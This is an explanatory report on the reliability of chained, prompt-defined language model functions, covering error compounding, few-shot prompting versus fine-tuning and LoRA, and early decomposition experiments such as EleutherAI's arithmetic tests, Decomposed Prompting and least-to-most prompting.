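# Pipelines of prompt-defined language model functions: how reliable they are, and what counts as one task

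## Functions defined by prompts, and the question of what a single task is

A language model is a program that takes a text, called a prompt, and generates a likely continuation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the prompt contains an instruction and some material to work on, a good enough model will carry out the instruction in its continuation. Programmers use this to make small tools, each with its own prompt, such as one that extracts dates from letters or one that checks a sum. Such a tool is called a prompt-defined function. It consists of a language model and a fixed prompt template, and it turns an input text into an output text.

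Programmers also chain these functions, feeding the output of one into the next, to get results that no single prompt gives. How often a chain produces the right result depends on how often each part does, and that rate depends on what counts as a part.

### Template, model, parser

The template is a text with a gap in it, for instance an instruction to list every factual claim in a passage, followed by a blank where the passage goes. The model continues the filled-in template. A parser, which is ordinary code, then turns the model's text into something other code can use, such as a list or a number. With $T$ for the template, $M$ for the model and $P$ for the parser, the function is

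$$f(x) = P(M(T(x))).$$

One invocation of the model is a call.

This report uses the word "function" somewhat loosely. A mathematical function returns the same output for the same input, but a language model usually draws each token at random from a set of likely ones, so two identical calls can differ. We therefore speak of the probability that a function gets an input right. The model is also part of the definition, so the same template with another model is another function. Customers face this change whenever a vendor withdraws a model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, barring safety or legal concerns, and advises customers to run representative requests on both the old model and its replacement before they switch.

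Suppose a museum sends out this press note: "The museum opened in 1987 and holds 1,200 paintings. Last year 36,500 people visited, about 1,000 a day." An editor who wants to check the note's accuracy against the museum's annual report could do so with three language model calls.

| Call | Instruction in the template | What fills the gap | Output after parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List every factual claim, one per line | The press note | Opened in 1987; holds 1,200 paintings; 36,500 visitors last year; about 1,000 visitors a day |
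| 2 | Mark each claim true or false, with a reason | The four claims and the annual report | True; true; true; false, because 36,500 over 365 days is 100 a day |
| 3 | Summarise the result for an editor | The marked claims | Three claims match the annual report. The daily figure should be 100, not 1,000. |

This is a pipeline, meaning several calls, possibly mixed with ordinary code, in which the output of one becomes input to another. Some pipeline errors are easy to detect and others are not. If call 2 produces a chatty paragraph where the parser needs a list of marks, the parser fails, and the program can stop or try again. If call 1 leaves out the fourth claim, everything still parses, calls 2 and 3 process their inputs correctly, and the editor is told that the press note is accurate. Call 3 did not cause that error, so step accuracy means the probability that one step is done correctly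 *given its input*. End-to-end accuracy is the probability that the final output of the whole pipeline is correct.

A step is whatever unit a given study treats as undivided. Call 2 contains four checks, one for each claim. A programmer could give each claim its own call, which would raise the number of calls from three to six without changing the work. The editor's request could therefore count as one task, three or six, and the example does not settle which. A figure for accuracy per step has no meaning unless the study defines a step.

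### Examples in the prompt, or further training

The templates above contain only instructions. One can also specify what one wants by examples. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020), in *GPT-3*, gives a simple case: a prompt that asks for the capitals of France, Spain and Lithuania, with the answer after each, and then asks for the capital of Brazil and breaks off. The likely continuation is the answer. This is few-shot prompting, which specifies a task by a handful of worked examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights alone. (The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets and that determine what the model produces.)

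Fine-tuning trains a model's weights further on examples of one task, after which the examples are no longer needed. A few-shot prompt has to include its examples in every call, and they take up room in the context window, the stretch of text a model can handle at once. Researchers disagree about what a few-shot prompt contributes, since it does not change the weights. On one view, the examples only locate a task that the model has already learned.

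Full fine-tuning updates every weight, produces a separate copy of the model for each task, and needs a lot of memory while it runs. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites a rule of thumb of 16 gigabytes of graphics-card memory per billion parameters. By that rule, a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 128 gigabytes.

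### How errors multiply

Take a chain of $n$ steps, all of which must succeed, and write $C_i$ for the event that step $i$ is correct. Probability theory gives

$$P(\text{all correct}) = P(C_1)\,P(C_2 \mid C_1)\cdots P(C_n \mid C_1,\dots,C_{n-1}).$$

If every factor on the right is the same number $p$, the product is $p^n$. For a hundred steps at 99 per cent each,

$$0.99^{100} = e^{100 \ln 0.99} \approx e^{-1.005} \approx 0.37.$$

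Error compounding is the fall in end-to-end accuracy as the number of steps grows. If a function errs once in a hundred uses, a chain of a hundred uses gives a wrong result in nearly two runs out of three. The chance of a correct result falls to half after about 69 steps. For the whole chain to be 99 per cent reliable, each step would have to succeed about 99.99 per cent of the time.

The formula rests on three assumptions, and researchers have since tested all of them.

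Independence means that success at one step carries no information about success at another. In the museum example, a badly scanned annual report would break independence by spoiling several checks together. For a given average step accuracy, this kind of clustering raises end-to-end accuracy. If 99 inputs in a hundred went right at every step and the other went wrong at every step, end-to-end accuracy would be 0.99, compared with 0.37 under independence. Dependence is harmful when a programmer repeats a call so that right answers can outvote wrong ones, because correlated errors tend to recur each time the same step is run, and voting does not remove them.

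The formula also assumes that $p$ is constant, so that step 100 is as easy as step 1. This is doubtful because a later step may require reading a longer text that contains earlier mistakes. Experiments with long running sums provide evidence on this.

The last assumption is that one wrong step ruins the result for good. Real pipelines can retry when a parser fails, or include a call that checks for mistakes. If such a check finds and repairs a share $c$ of the errors, step accuracy rises from $p$ to $p + (1-p)c$. With $p = 0.99$ and $c = 0.9$, step accuracy becomes 0.999, and a hundred-step pipeline succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Some errors also do no harm. For example, a misspelt name in the list of claims may not change the editor's summary.

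If a single call carries out $k$ of the $n$ steps, its accuracy is $p^k$ and the chain needs $n/k$ calls, so the accuracy of the whole chain is $(p^k)^{n/k}$, which is still $p^n$. Under this model, granularity, meaning the number of steps given to each call, has no effect on reliability. Dividing a task can therefore make it more reliable only if the model is wrong in some respect. For example, ten steps in one call might succeed less often than $p^{10}$, or small pieces might allow checks that large ones do not. Both possibilities need to be tested by experiment, since the arithmetic alone supports neither.

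### The argument of 2020

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Most of the paper's results came from few-shot prompts on standard language benchmarks. nostalgebraist was not impressed. In a post, he described GPT-3 as a bigger version of its predecessor, GPT-2, and noted that accuracy in one of the paper's plots rose between zero and one worked examples, then stayed roughly flat as more were added. In a later review of the post, he added that few-shot scores level with those of BERT, a far smaller model that people routinely fine-tuned, were if anything an argument against prompting.

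This view reflected nostalgebraist's habits as a practitioner. In the comments below the post, he wrote that spending a few days preparing a supervised dataset (inputs paired with the right outputs) for his exact problem tended to work better than anything he could make without one. He assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting for real work. Then OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside programs through an API, a service that receives a prompt from a program and sends text back. Nostalgebraist admitted in the same review that the release "blindsided" him.

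He returned to the question after that announcement, in a long reply to a reader, and this time he began with the advantages of prompts. Anyone who can type English can try an idea in minutes. He was more interested in being able to define any number of language functions and compose them without keeping a new model for each. He could already fine-tune BERT in about fifteen minutes on a rented cloud machine, but a program then had to hold a whole fine-tuned model in memory, about 1.3 gigabytes for the larger BERT, for every operation it might need.

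Prompts need less of that memory but take longer to run. A hundred prompts take up less than a megabyte, plus one very large model that serves them all, compared with 130 gigabytes for a hundred fine-tuned BERTs. Each function now runs on the large model, which is slower, and the delays add up when a pipeline calls functions in sequence. With twenty calls, the user waits two seconds if each call takes a tenth of a second, and more than three minutes if each takes ten seconds. In 2020 nobody outside OpenAI had good figures for this, and he thought the figures would determine whether a given project was possible.

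Besides latency, he objected to GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens, which left little room to say what one wanted. He ran a blog bot on a GPT-2 that he had fine-tuned on about 3.65 million tokens of his own posts, and a 2,048-token prompt could not convey what the bot had learned from them. The text game AI Dungeon was an early and popular use of GPT-3, but its makers had also fine-tuned the model. Before he learned this, the game had looked like a counterexample.

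A prompt also does not improve with use. A product gathers data as people use it, and a company can train on that data, but a few-shot function can use only what fits in the context window. He also doubted that people with serious applications were short of data. An expert can annotate about a thousand examples in a day or two, which was plenty for the fine-tuned models of the time, while the few-shot tests on one standard benchmark used 32.

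He also objected to composition in particular, based on an experience early in his career. He had tried to combine the outputs of several excellent general-purpose models, and it went badly because each did what its makers had trained it to do, which was not quite what he needed. He eventually succeeded with a system he trained on about a thousand of his own annotations. This is one person's recollection, without measurements. He also had no way to adjust the models he combined, whereas anyone can rewrite a prompt. His experience still applies to prompts in one respect, which is that every function in a chain has to do exactly what the next one needs. If a general component does something only close to that, the mismatch affects the functions after it.

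He left one consideration off his list, though it had been his main reason at the start. Fine-tuned models handle new inputs better than prompted ones, so he had thought that anyone serious about a task would fine-tune a model for it. He came to see that this raises the question of what counts as a single task, which he called a "mereology problem" after the branch of philosophy that deals with parts and wholes. If every fine-tuned model takes a gigabyte of memory, people can fine-tune for only a few tasks and have to divide a goal into a few large, hard ones, but if a function takes only a line of text, they can divide the same goal into many small tasks, each perhaps easy enough for a prompt.

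In the museum example, the first approach means collecting a thousand press notes with finished summaries and training one model to turn the notes into summaries. The second means writing three prompts. The next project can reuse the prompt that extracts claims, and may not need any new functions.

When a fine-tuned model beats a few-shot prompt on a benchmark, the benchmark compares them on a task that somebody chose, usually with fine-tuning in mind. It doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model would also beat a chain of prompts that reaches the same result in smaller steps.

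He granted only that a chain could have an advantage, with no evidence yet that anyone had achieved one. He made the advantage conditional on latency, and the $p^n$ model adds a second condition, that each step be a good deal easier than the whole job. If one fine-tuned model does the whole job correctly 90 per cent of the time, a chain of five prompts with no recovery has to average about 98 per cent per step to match it, and a chain of ten about 99. Some goals, such as imitating one person's prose style, may not divide into such easy steps, and even where they do, somebody has to find the steps. The objection about specification applies to each small prompt as much as to a large one.

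### What has changed since

The context window has changed more than any other constraint. OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the model, which was released in September 2026. That is about 500 times the window of GPT-3. A thousand annotated examples of 200 tokens each now easily fit in a prompt, so developers no longer have to choose between 32 examples in a prompt and a thousand for training. The blog bot's 3.65 million tokens would still not fit. For prompts above 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI also doubles the input price of the whole request and raises the output price by half.

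Below that threshold, the price of reusing a long prompt has dropped because providers now cache it, storing the model's work on the fixed part and charging less to read it again. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists its most capable model at 8 dollars per million input tokens, 10 dollars per million to write to the cache and 40 cents per million to read from it. The thousand examples would cost 2 dollars once and 8 cents in each later call while the cache lasts, which has been at least thirty minutes since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Small functions cost far less. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, a model meant for routine work. At those rates, a hundred calls with 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens each cost about a cent and a half in total, so price is hardly an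 objection to pipelines of simple functions any more.

Latency is harder to judge. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra rates its speed as "Fast" but gives no time in seconds, and a quicker mode costs twice as much. For the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also sells an "Ultrafast" mode through the API, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks from fewer output tokens, which should shorten the wait, since tokens are generated one after another. *Scute* (2026), a paper on a research system for running many fine-tuned variants of a model at once, reports about 35 milliseconds per token. At that rate, an answer of 100 tokens takes 3.5 seconds, and ten such answers in sequence take 35 seconds. Commercial services may well be faster. Calls that do not depend on each other, like the four checks on the press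 note, can run at the same time, but a call that needs another's output must wait for it.

The memory premise has held up worst, because fine-tuned functions have become small. The usual method is now low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each large weight matrix $W$, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and trains only an addition to it, $XY^{\top}$, where $X$ and $Y$ have $r$ columns each. That means training and storing $(m+n)r$ numbers instead of $mn$, and $r$ can be very small. For RoBERTa-large, which has 335 million parameters, about as many as the larger BERT, Li and colleagues report roughly 0.8 million added parameters. At four bytes each, that is about 3 megabytes per function, compared with the 1.3 gigabytes nostalgebraist counted.

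All the functions share one base model, so each new one adds very little memory. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), which describes software that sends each request to a suitable model, gives an example with six tasks. Six full copies of a model with 150 million parameters would have 900 million parameters in total. One copy with six of these additions, known as adapters, has about 150.3 million, or about a sixth as many.

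The delay from extra adapters can also be small. In *Scute*, each additional adapter adds 0.05 to 0.16 milliseconds per token. Companies already deploy thousands of specialised models on one shared base this way, according to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026). But *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports severe slowdowns when adapters of different ranks (the $r$ above) compete for the same machines.

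So storage no longer forces anyone who fine-tunes to divide a goal into a few large tasks. It did not strictly force them to in 2020 either, since a single model can be trained on many tasks at once, as people did with BERT. The two approaches still differ in how much work it takes to define a task. At nostalgebraist's estimate of a day or two of annotation per task, a hundred fine-tuned functions take at least a hundred days of an expert's time, while a hundred prompts take perhaps a week. Small tasks are therefore still quicker to define by prompt, though because of annotation time rather than the storage limits he cited.

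He had also written that he would no longer have these worries if OpenAI found a way to store and run fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 for many customers. OpenAI later sold fine-tuning but is now closing the service. It shut out organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 and those without recent use of a fine-tuned model on 2 July. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training from 6 January 2027. GPT-6 Astra does not support fine-tuning. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company told developers that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster".

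That is a seller's account of its own decision, and OpenAI's documentation was less sweeping. As late as June 2026, OpenAI's *Model optimization* still listed three advantages of fine-tuning: it can use more examples than fit in a context window, it allows shorter prompts, and it can make a smaller, cheaper model good at a particular task. Sawers notes that Google and Amazon still offer managed fine-tuning of the Gemini and Claude models. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) reports that Crusoe, a cloud company, launched such a service in July for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI also set 30 November 2026 as the end date for prompts stored on its servers and advised customers to move them into their own application code, where each function is a few lines of text.

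## Two early few-shot pipelines: nested arithmetic and Decomposed Prompting

In 2020 nostalgebraist suggested, without experimental evidence, that chains of small prompts might do what one prompt could not. Researchers soon ran experiments with such chains on GPT-3 and its close successors. OpenAI has since withdrawn those models, and the accuracy figures are now only of historical interest, but the experiments are still useful because they separate several ways a chain can fail.

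### Nested sums in a single call

Factored cognition is the idea of dividing a hard problem into pieces small enough for a limited reasoner to solve. EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition*, a write-up by an open research group, describes a test of this idea on GPT-3 with arithmetic, which is easy to generate and to mark. A typical problem is $(2 + (5 - 1) \times 8) \times 9$. One solves it from the inside out, rewriting the whole expression each time:

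$$(2 + 4 \times 8) \times 9 = (2 + 32) \times 9 = 34 \times 9 = 306.$$

The depth of a problem is the minimum number of operations that must be done in sequence. Every prompt contained ten worked examples. In the stepwise setting, the examples showed each intermediate line, and GPT-3 wrote up to 256 tokens. The value after the last equals sign counted as its answer. In the direct setting, the examples gave only problems and answers.

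| Depth | Written steps (% correct) | Direct answer (% correct) | Direct answer with padding (% correct) | Constant rate per level (%) | Malformed stepwise outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35 | 15.40 | 13.90 | 66.35 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 39.45 | 4.40 | 2.75 | 44.0 | 25.75 |
| 3 | 17.20 | 1.60 | 1.45 | 29.2 | 46.25 |

Writing out the steps made GPT-3 about four times as accurate at depth 1 and about eleven times as accurate at depth 3. But GPT-3 did all the steps of a problem in one call, so this was a long step-by-step answer rather than a pipeline.

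The fifth column applies the $p^n$ model with one level of depth as the unit, so $p = 0.6635$. A level is not the same as an operation, since EleutherAI compares depth 1 to a task in the GPT-3 paper that combines three digits with two operations. Measured accuracy is below the model's prediction by about 5 points at depth 2 and 12 at depth 3.

Formatting may explain most of that gap. EleutherAI called an output malformed if it had the wrong number of steps or contained a step that did not parse, usually because of unbalanced brackets. If every malformed output was also wrong, GPT-3 got 69.5, 53.1 and 32.0 per cent of its well-formed outputs right at depths 1, 2 and 3. A constant success rate of 69.5 per cent per level of depth predicts 48.3 per cent at depth 2 and 33.5 per cent at depth 3, so the only remaining shortfall would be about 1.5 percentage points at depth 3.

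Another of EleutherAI's measurements doesn't fit this account. Among well-formed outputs, the share of steps that were wrong rose with depth, from 33.8 to 59.3 to 79.6 per cent. A wrong value normally carries through to the end, so at least as large a share of the final answers should have been wrong. At depth 2, that would leave at most about 41 per cent of well-formed outputs right. Most likely, some malformed outputs, such as those that skipped a line, still ended in the right answer. In that case formatting explains less, and the steps themselves became harder with depth, as EleutherAI also suspected. Each line copies everything not yet evaluated, so a step in a deep expression involves more numbers and brackets than the same sum in a shallow one.

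Some forms of written steps do not help. In MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, the worked steps in the prompt at first did not improve GPT-3's plain addition.

### Written steps or just more computation

A language model runs its whole network once for each token, so a longer output gives it more computation before the answer. EleutherAI controlled for this by padding the direct prompt with spaces before the equals sign until it was as long as the stepwise version, and accuracy fell slightly. GPT-3 therefore benefited from the content of the steps, at least as far as spaces can test the effect of extra computation. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), the choice of filler mattered a lot for newer models. Some tokens raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by up to 12 points, while more than 64 copies of a dedicated padding token greatly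 lowered it for all but one model.

The control would give a different result on some recent models. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* cites earlier findings that models released before 2024 gained nothing from meaningless tokens, but reports a gain for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. When the model had to answer competition mathematics problems immediately, its accuracy rose from 45 to 51 per cent if it was first given a string of counting numbers. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found a larger effect in DeepSeek V3, whose accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31 to 61 per cent. They could also read intermediate values from the model's internal state at the filler positions. When DeepSeek V3 failed to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of two elements, its internal state contained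 both numbers but not their sum. A call may therefore carry out several steps even when it prints none.

Filler does not help a model that is far from solving the task. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the large model Qwen3.5-397B answered 0.9 per cent of multi-step arithmetic problems correctly when given ten examples with short answers, and adding filler made no difference. Even stronger models can reliably solve only short problems when they answer directly. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* estimates that Opus 4.5 solves 50 per cent of problems that would take a typical entrant in an American school mathematics competition 3.5 minutes. This figure is rough because Opus 4.5 itself estimated the times.

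### Branched functions, with a call for each part

EleutherAI's other arithmetic test used separate calls. The prompt defined a series of functions, each built from two uses of the one before, for instance

$$f(x) = 4(x-1) + 4(x+2), \quad g(x) = 5f(x+2) + 2f(x-1), \quad h(x) = g(x+3) + 2g(x-3).$$

To evaluate $h(1)$, a decomposition call lists the values it depends on, $g(4)$ and $g(-2)$. Further decomposition calls list the values those depend on, $f(6)$, $f(3)$, $f(0)$ and $f(-3)$. Recombination calls then compute 52, 28, 4 and −20 for $f$, use these to get 316 and −20 for $g$, and finally compute $h(1) = 316 + 2 \times (-20) = 276$. When a call involved several operations, GPT-3 wrote out its steps as in the nested test.

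This pipeline was right 22.0, 5.7 and 0.9 per cent of the time at depths 1 to 3, compared with 2.8, 0.6 and 0.0 per cent for direct answers. Whether a constant success rate fits these results depends on what counts as one unit. If the unit is a level, 22 per cent at depth 1 predicts 4.8 and 1.1 per cent for the next two depths, close to what EleutherAI measured. If the unit is a single value of $f$, depth 3 needs four of them, and four independent successes at 22 per cent each happen only 0.2 per cent of the time, well below the measured 0.9 per cent even before any mistake in $g$ or $h$. The successes must have clustered. Some functions have easier coefficients than others, and in one printed example both terms of $h$ use the same value of $g$, so a single success counts twice.

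The worked examples also contain errors, at least as EleutherAI printed them. One evaluates $4 \times 8 + 4 \times 11$ as $35 + 38$ and then gives the correct total of 76. Others look up arguments that the definition of $g$ does not require. If GPT-3 received the examples in this form, they did not correctly specify the function being tested, and the results may understate what the pipeline could do.

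After the synthetic sums, EleutherAI tested GPT-3 on MathQA, a set of word problems with five answer options each, where guessing gives 20 per cent. GPT-3 scored 21.81 per cent with no examples, 20.77 with five examples, and 22.48 with five examples and a separate reasoning step. The decomposition had no measurable benefit. EleutherAI attributed this to noisy data and to the explanations that served as examples, which often left out the hard part, such as recognising that a problem calls for distance = speed × time. GPT-3 could imitate the form of such an explanation and still have to work out the hard part within a single token. Unlike a nested expression, a word problem doesn't show the solver what to do next, so somebody has to find the steps first.

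### A library of functions

The nested and branched tests used different problems, so they cannot show whether separate calls are better than one long answer. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on the same problems. Its system has a controlling prompt, the decomposer, whose examples show only how to divide a task into questions and which function should answer each one. The functions are kept in a shared library and have their own prompts and examples. A short program passes questions and answers between the decomposer and the functions until the decomposer signals that it has finished, then returns the last answer.

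In an example from Khot and colleagues, the task is to take the first letter of every word in "Jack Ryan" and join the letters with a space. The GPT-3 version they worked with was bad at finding a letter at a given position in a word, so they made that function a small pipeline. If each question from a decomposer counts as one call, the whole task takes sixteen calls.

| Calls | Function | Work | Output |
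|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decomposer | Choose the first question | Ask the splitter for the words |
| 2 | Splitter | Split "Jack Ryan" into words | Jack, Ryan |
| 3 | Decomposer | Choose the next question | Ask for the first letter of each word |
| 4–8 | Letter finder | Have the splitter number the letters of "Jack", then pick number 1 | J |
| 9–13 | Letter finder | Do the same for "Ryan" | R |
| 14 | Decomposer | Choose the next question | Ask the joiner to join the letters with a space |
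| 15 | Joiner | Join J and R with a space | J R |
| 16 | Decomposer | Check for further questions | Finished |

The letter finder takes five calls per word: three to its own decomposer, one to the splitter, and one to a function that picks an item from a numbered list. Ordinary code repeats the question for each word. In this trace, the splitter divides both a name into words and a word into letters, which is the kind of reuse nostalgebraist had in mind.

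A function in the library can be a prompt, a trained model or ordinary code. To find the country where the roller coaster Lost Gravity was made, the pipeline searches Wikipedia for the manufacturer, finds Mack Rides, and searches again for that company's country. On three sets of such questions, searching in steps did better than a single search with the original question in every case but one, where the results were about equal.

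A function can also call itself on a shorter input. To reverse a list, the decomposer splits it in half, asks for the reversal of each half, and joins the results in the opposite order. An ordinary prompt reverses any piece of about three items or fewer. With this method, an older and weaker GPT-3 model could reverse lists longer than any in its examples, which it could not do otherwise. The total number of calls grows in proportion to the list's length $n$, because each half needs its own calls. Khot and colleagues say the number of calls is proportional to $\log n$, but that is the number of successive rounds.

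### The same steps in one call or in many

The usual alternative to such pipelines was chain-of-thought prompting, where the examples in a single prompt show reasoning before each answer, as in EleutherAI's stepwise setting. For the letter task, Khot and colleagues wrote one chain-of-thought prompt in the usual style and another that spelled out their pipeline's exact procedure, including the numbered letters. They tested letter position 3, which none of the examples covered, on names of three to five words, with 100 test cases per condition.

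The pipeline was close to 100 per cent accurate at every length. Both chain-of-thought prompts were less accurate and got worse as the names grew longer, even the one with the same procedure as the pipeline. By the count above, a five-word name takes 31 calls. For the chain to be right 95 per cent of the time, each call has to succeed about 99.8 per cent of the time, so the individual functions must have been very reliable.

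Under the $p^n$ model, moving the same steps from one call into many should have made no difference. Khot and colleagues found the same kinds of mistakes in both arrangements, such as picking "c" as the third letter of "Nancy", but more of them in the single call. Separating the calls may have reduced the mistakes, but so may the examples, since each function had its own. The function that picks an item from a list had six, covering both words and letters, while the long prompt had three complete solutions to demonstrate every step. Khot and colleagues count the dedicated examples as an advantage of their method, and in practice they are, but the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from better examples and how much from isolating the steps.

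A related method, least-to-most prompting, gives cleaner evidence. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which uses one prompt to break a problem into subproblems from easiest to hardest. The model then solves them in order using a second prompt, which includes the earlier answers each time. Zhou and colleagues tested this on joining the last letters of a list of words, with 500 lists at each length. For "think, machine, learning", the model first solves "think, machine", which gives "ke", and then adds "g". The chain-of-thought prompt used the same two lists as examples but built every answer from scratch.

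Each rate per added word in this table is the $(L-1)$th root of the published accuracy on a list of $L$ words.

| Words in list | Chain-of-thought (%) | Rate per added word (%) | Least-to-most (%) | Rate per added word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2 | 94.4 | 94.0 | 98.0 |
| 8 | 50.2 | 90.6 | 83.0 | 97.4 |
| 12 | 31.8 | 90.1 | 74.0 | 97.3 |

Least-to-most prompting comes close to the $p^n$ model, with $p$ nearly constant. In the single call, $p$ drops as the list grows. The five chain-of-thought failures that Zhou and colleagues print suggest why. In all five, the model named the last letter of every word correctly but joined the letters wrongly. It had to join up to twelve letters at once, whereas a least-to-most call adds only one letter to a string. Joining also accounted for 19 of 20 sampled least-to-most failures at twelve words. In a library of functions, a line of ordinary code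 could join the letters without error.

Using eight examples raised chain-of-thought accuracy at twelve words to only 38.4 per cent, which did not close the gap. A much weaker model got almost no answers right with either method at that length, so splitting a task into small steps helps only when the model can already do those steps.

The benefit also depended on how obvious the division into steps was. On SCAN, a benchmark that asks for a sequence of actions to match a command such as "look thrice after jump", least-to-most prompting reached 99.7 per cent on commands with long action sequences, against 16.2 per cent for chain-of-thought. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it reached 62.39 per cent against 60.87. Zhou and colleagues put both stages into a single call for this test. The gain was larger, about six points, on problems of five or more steps. Almost every GSM8K problem that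 the method got wrong became solvable once a person supplied the right decomposition, so the hard part, as with MathQA, was finding the steps rather than carrying them out. A decomposition prompt written for mathematics also did not work for common-sense questions.

Because the benchmarks scored only the final output, some errors counted against the model came from the parser that extracted its answer. Chain-of-thought systems often used a fixed text pattern for this, which missed answers phrased differently. Khot and colleagues replaced the pattern with another GPT-3 call that extracted the answer from the reasoning. Accuracy rose from 36 to 50.6 per cent on GSM8K and from 78 to 95 per cent on MultiArith, a simpler set of word problems.

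### Chains that people can edit

In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2022) studied how pipelines serve people working on tasks other than benchmarks. From 73 existing demonstrations, they identified eight operations that a model could handle in one call. Classification sorts or checks an input. Factual queries, free generation and listing ideas produce new text. Extracting information, rewriting, splitting a text into points and composing points into a text rearrange existing text. For example, one pipeline turns blunt feedback on a talk into a friendly and useful note. The first call splits the feedback into separate problems, further calls suggest remedies for each, and the last call composes a paragraph. Users could edit the prompts, the intermediate results and the connections between calls.

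Twenty employees of a large software company each did one of two tasks, rewriting such feedback or making French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Each did the task once with a ready-made chain and once in a plain text box, in varying order, using Google's LaMDA both times. Two raters who did not know which tool had produced which result preferred the chained version 85 and 80 per cent of the time. Participants rated their control over the system at 6.2 out of 7 with the chain and 4.5 without, and the time they took did not differ significantly. They also ran single steps to find where a bad result came from, much as programmers use unit tests. These results reflect a person and a chain working together, since participants could correct the text between calls. Wu and colleagues had also designed the chains for these tasks. Nine participants found chains more complex and harder to learn. Splitting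 a task can also lose information. If a speaker fails to engage the audience because she speaks too quietly, separate calls treat these as unrelated problems.

### After models learned to reason in steps

Since then, developers have trained models to write their own intermediate steps, largely through reinforcement learning that rewards outputs ending in a correct answer. The model can then divide a problem within a single call, without worked examples of how to divide it. *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of this kind of training, lists least-to-most among the prompting methods that draw out abilities a model already has. Training can also include advice that people once put in prompts. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training runs that use a short prompt with runs that use a long prompt recommending strategies, such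 as analysing the question, and even words, such as "wait".

Some larger systems also use decomposition as a component. In *RL of Thoughts* (2025), "decompose" is one of several actions available while a model works on a problem. Its three hand-written prompts list the subtasks, solve them in order with access to the earlier results, and summarise the outcome, much like a least-to-most pipeline. Unlike in that pipeline, reinforcement learning steers the choice of action. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a separate model to write the sub-questions, which then guide the reasoning model. Both address the problem seen with MathQA and GSM8K, that one fixed prompt cannot cover all the ways problems divide.

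If a model reasons well in one call, there is less reason to split arithmetic and letter tasks into separate functions. This has less effect on the other benefits of a function library, such as being able to replace one function with a search engine or test it on its own. Some researchers also still use structured prompts to improve reasoning. *BRAID* (2025) argues that models such as GPT-5, when set to reason at length, often write long traces without a matching gain in accuracy, and proposes a more tightly structured prompt to fix this.

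## Keeping a running sum: why accuracy falls over a long chain

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied the $p^n$ model to single tokens. At a debate at New York University in March 2023, he argued that language models are "doomed" because they generate text one token at a time. If each token has probability $e$ of taking an answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. In a thread about the debate, copied in the Japanese note *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he added that training can make $e$ smaller but cannot remove the problem.

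Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the argument needs the three assumptions of the $p^n$ model: a constant error rate, independence and no recovery. LeCun acknowledged the independence assumption. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes a slide that states it beside the formula, and in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* he called it "a very strong assumption". Fridman asked whether the truth in the training data might pull a model back towards correct answers, and LeCun thought it would not. He said that fine-tuning can cover perhaps 80 per cent of what people ask, but that the remaining prompts are far too numerous for any training to cover.

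Whether an error can be repaired depends on the task. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes the no-repair assumption as the condition that adding tokens never brings an output closer to the correct one. A writer who gets a date wrong in an essay can correct it in the next sentence, so essays need not meet this condition. A running total comes closer to meeting it, because each new total builds on the last.

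### How long a chain a given accuracy allows

Sinha and colleagues (2025) used the same formula to ask how long a chain a model can complete with a chosen probability $s$. They call this number of steps the horizon length, $H$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives $H \ln p = \ln s$, so

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An even chance of success means $s = 0.5$. The horizon is then the 69 steps mentioned earlier for a step accuracy of 0.99, and about 693 steps for 0.999. When $p$ is close to 1, $H$ is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

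Razied, a forum writer whose defence of LeCun appears in *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, considered this a poor return, since halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat but would "merely" double the length of coherent text. Sinha and colleagues drew the opposite lesson, because a rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks small on a single-step benchmark but makes the horizon ten times longer. The same improvement in accuracy also adds more steps when accuracy is already close to perfect. Going from 98 to 98.1 per cent adds about two steps, whereas going from 99.8 to 99.9 adds almost 350.

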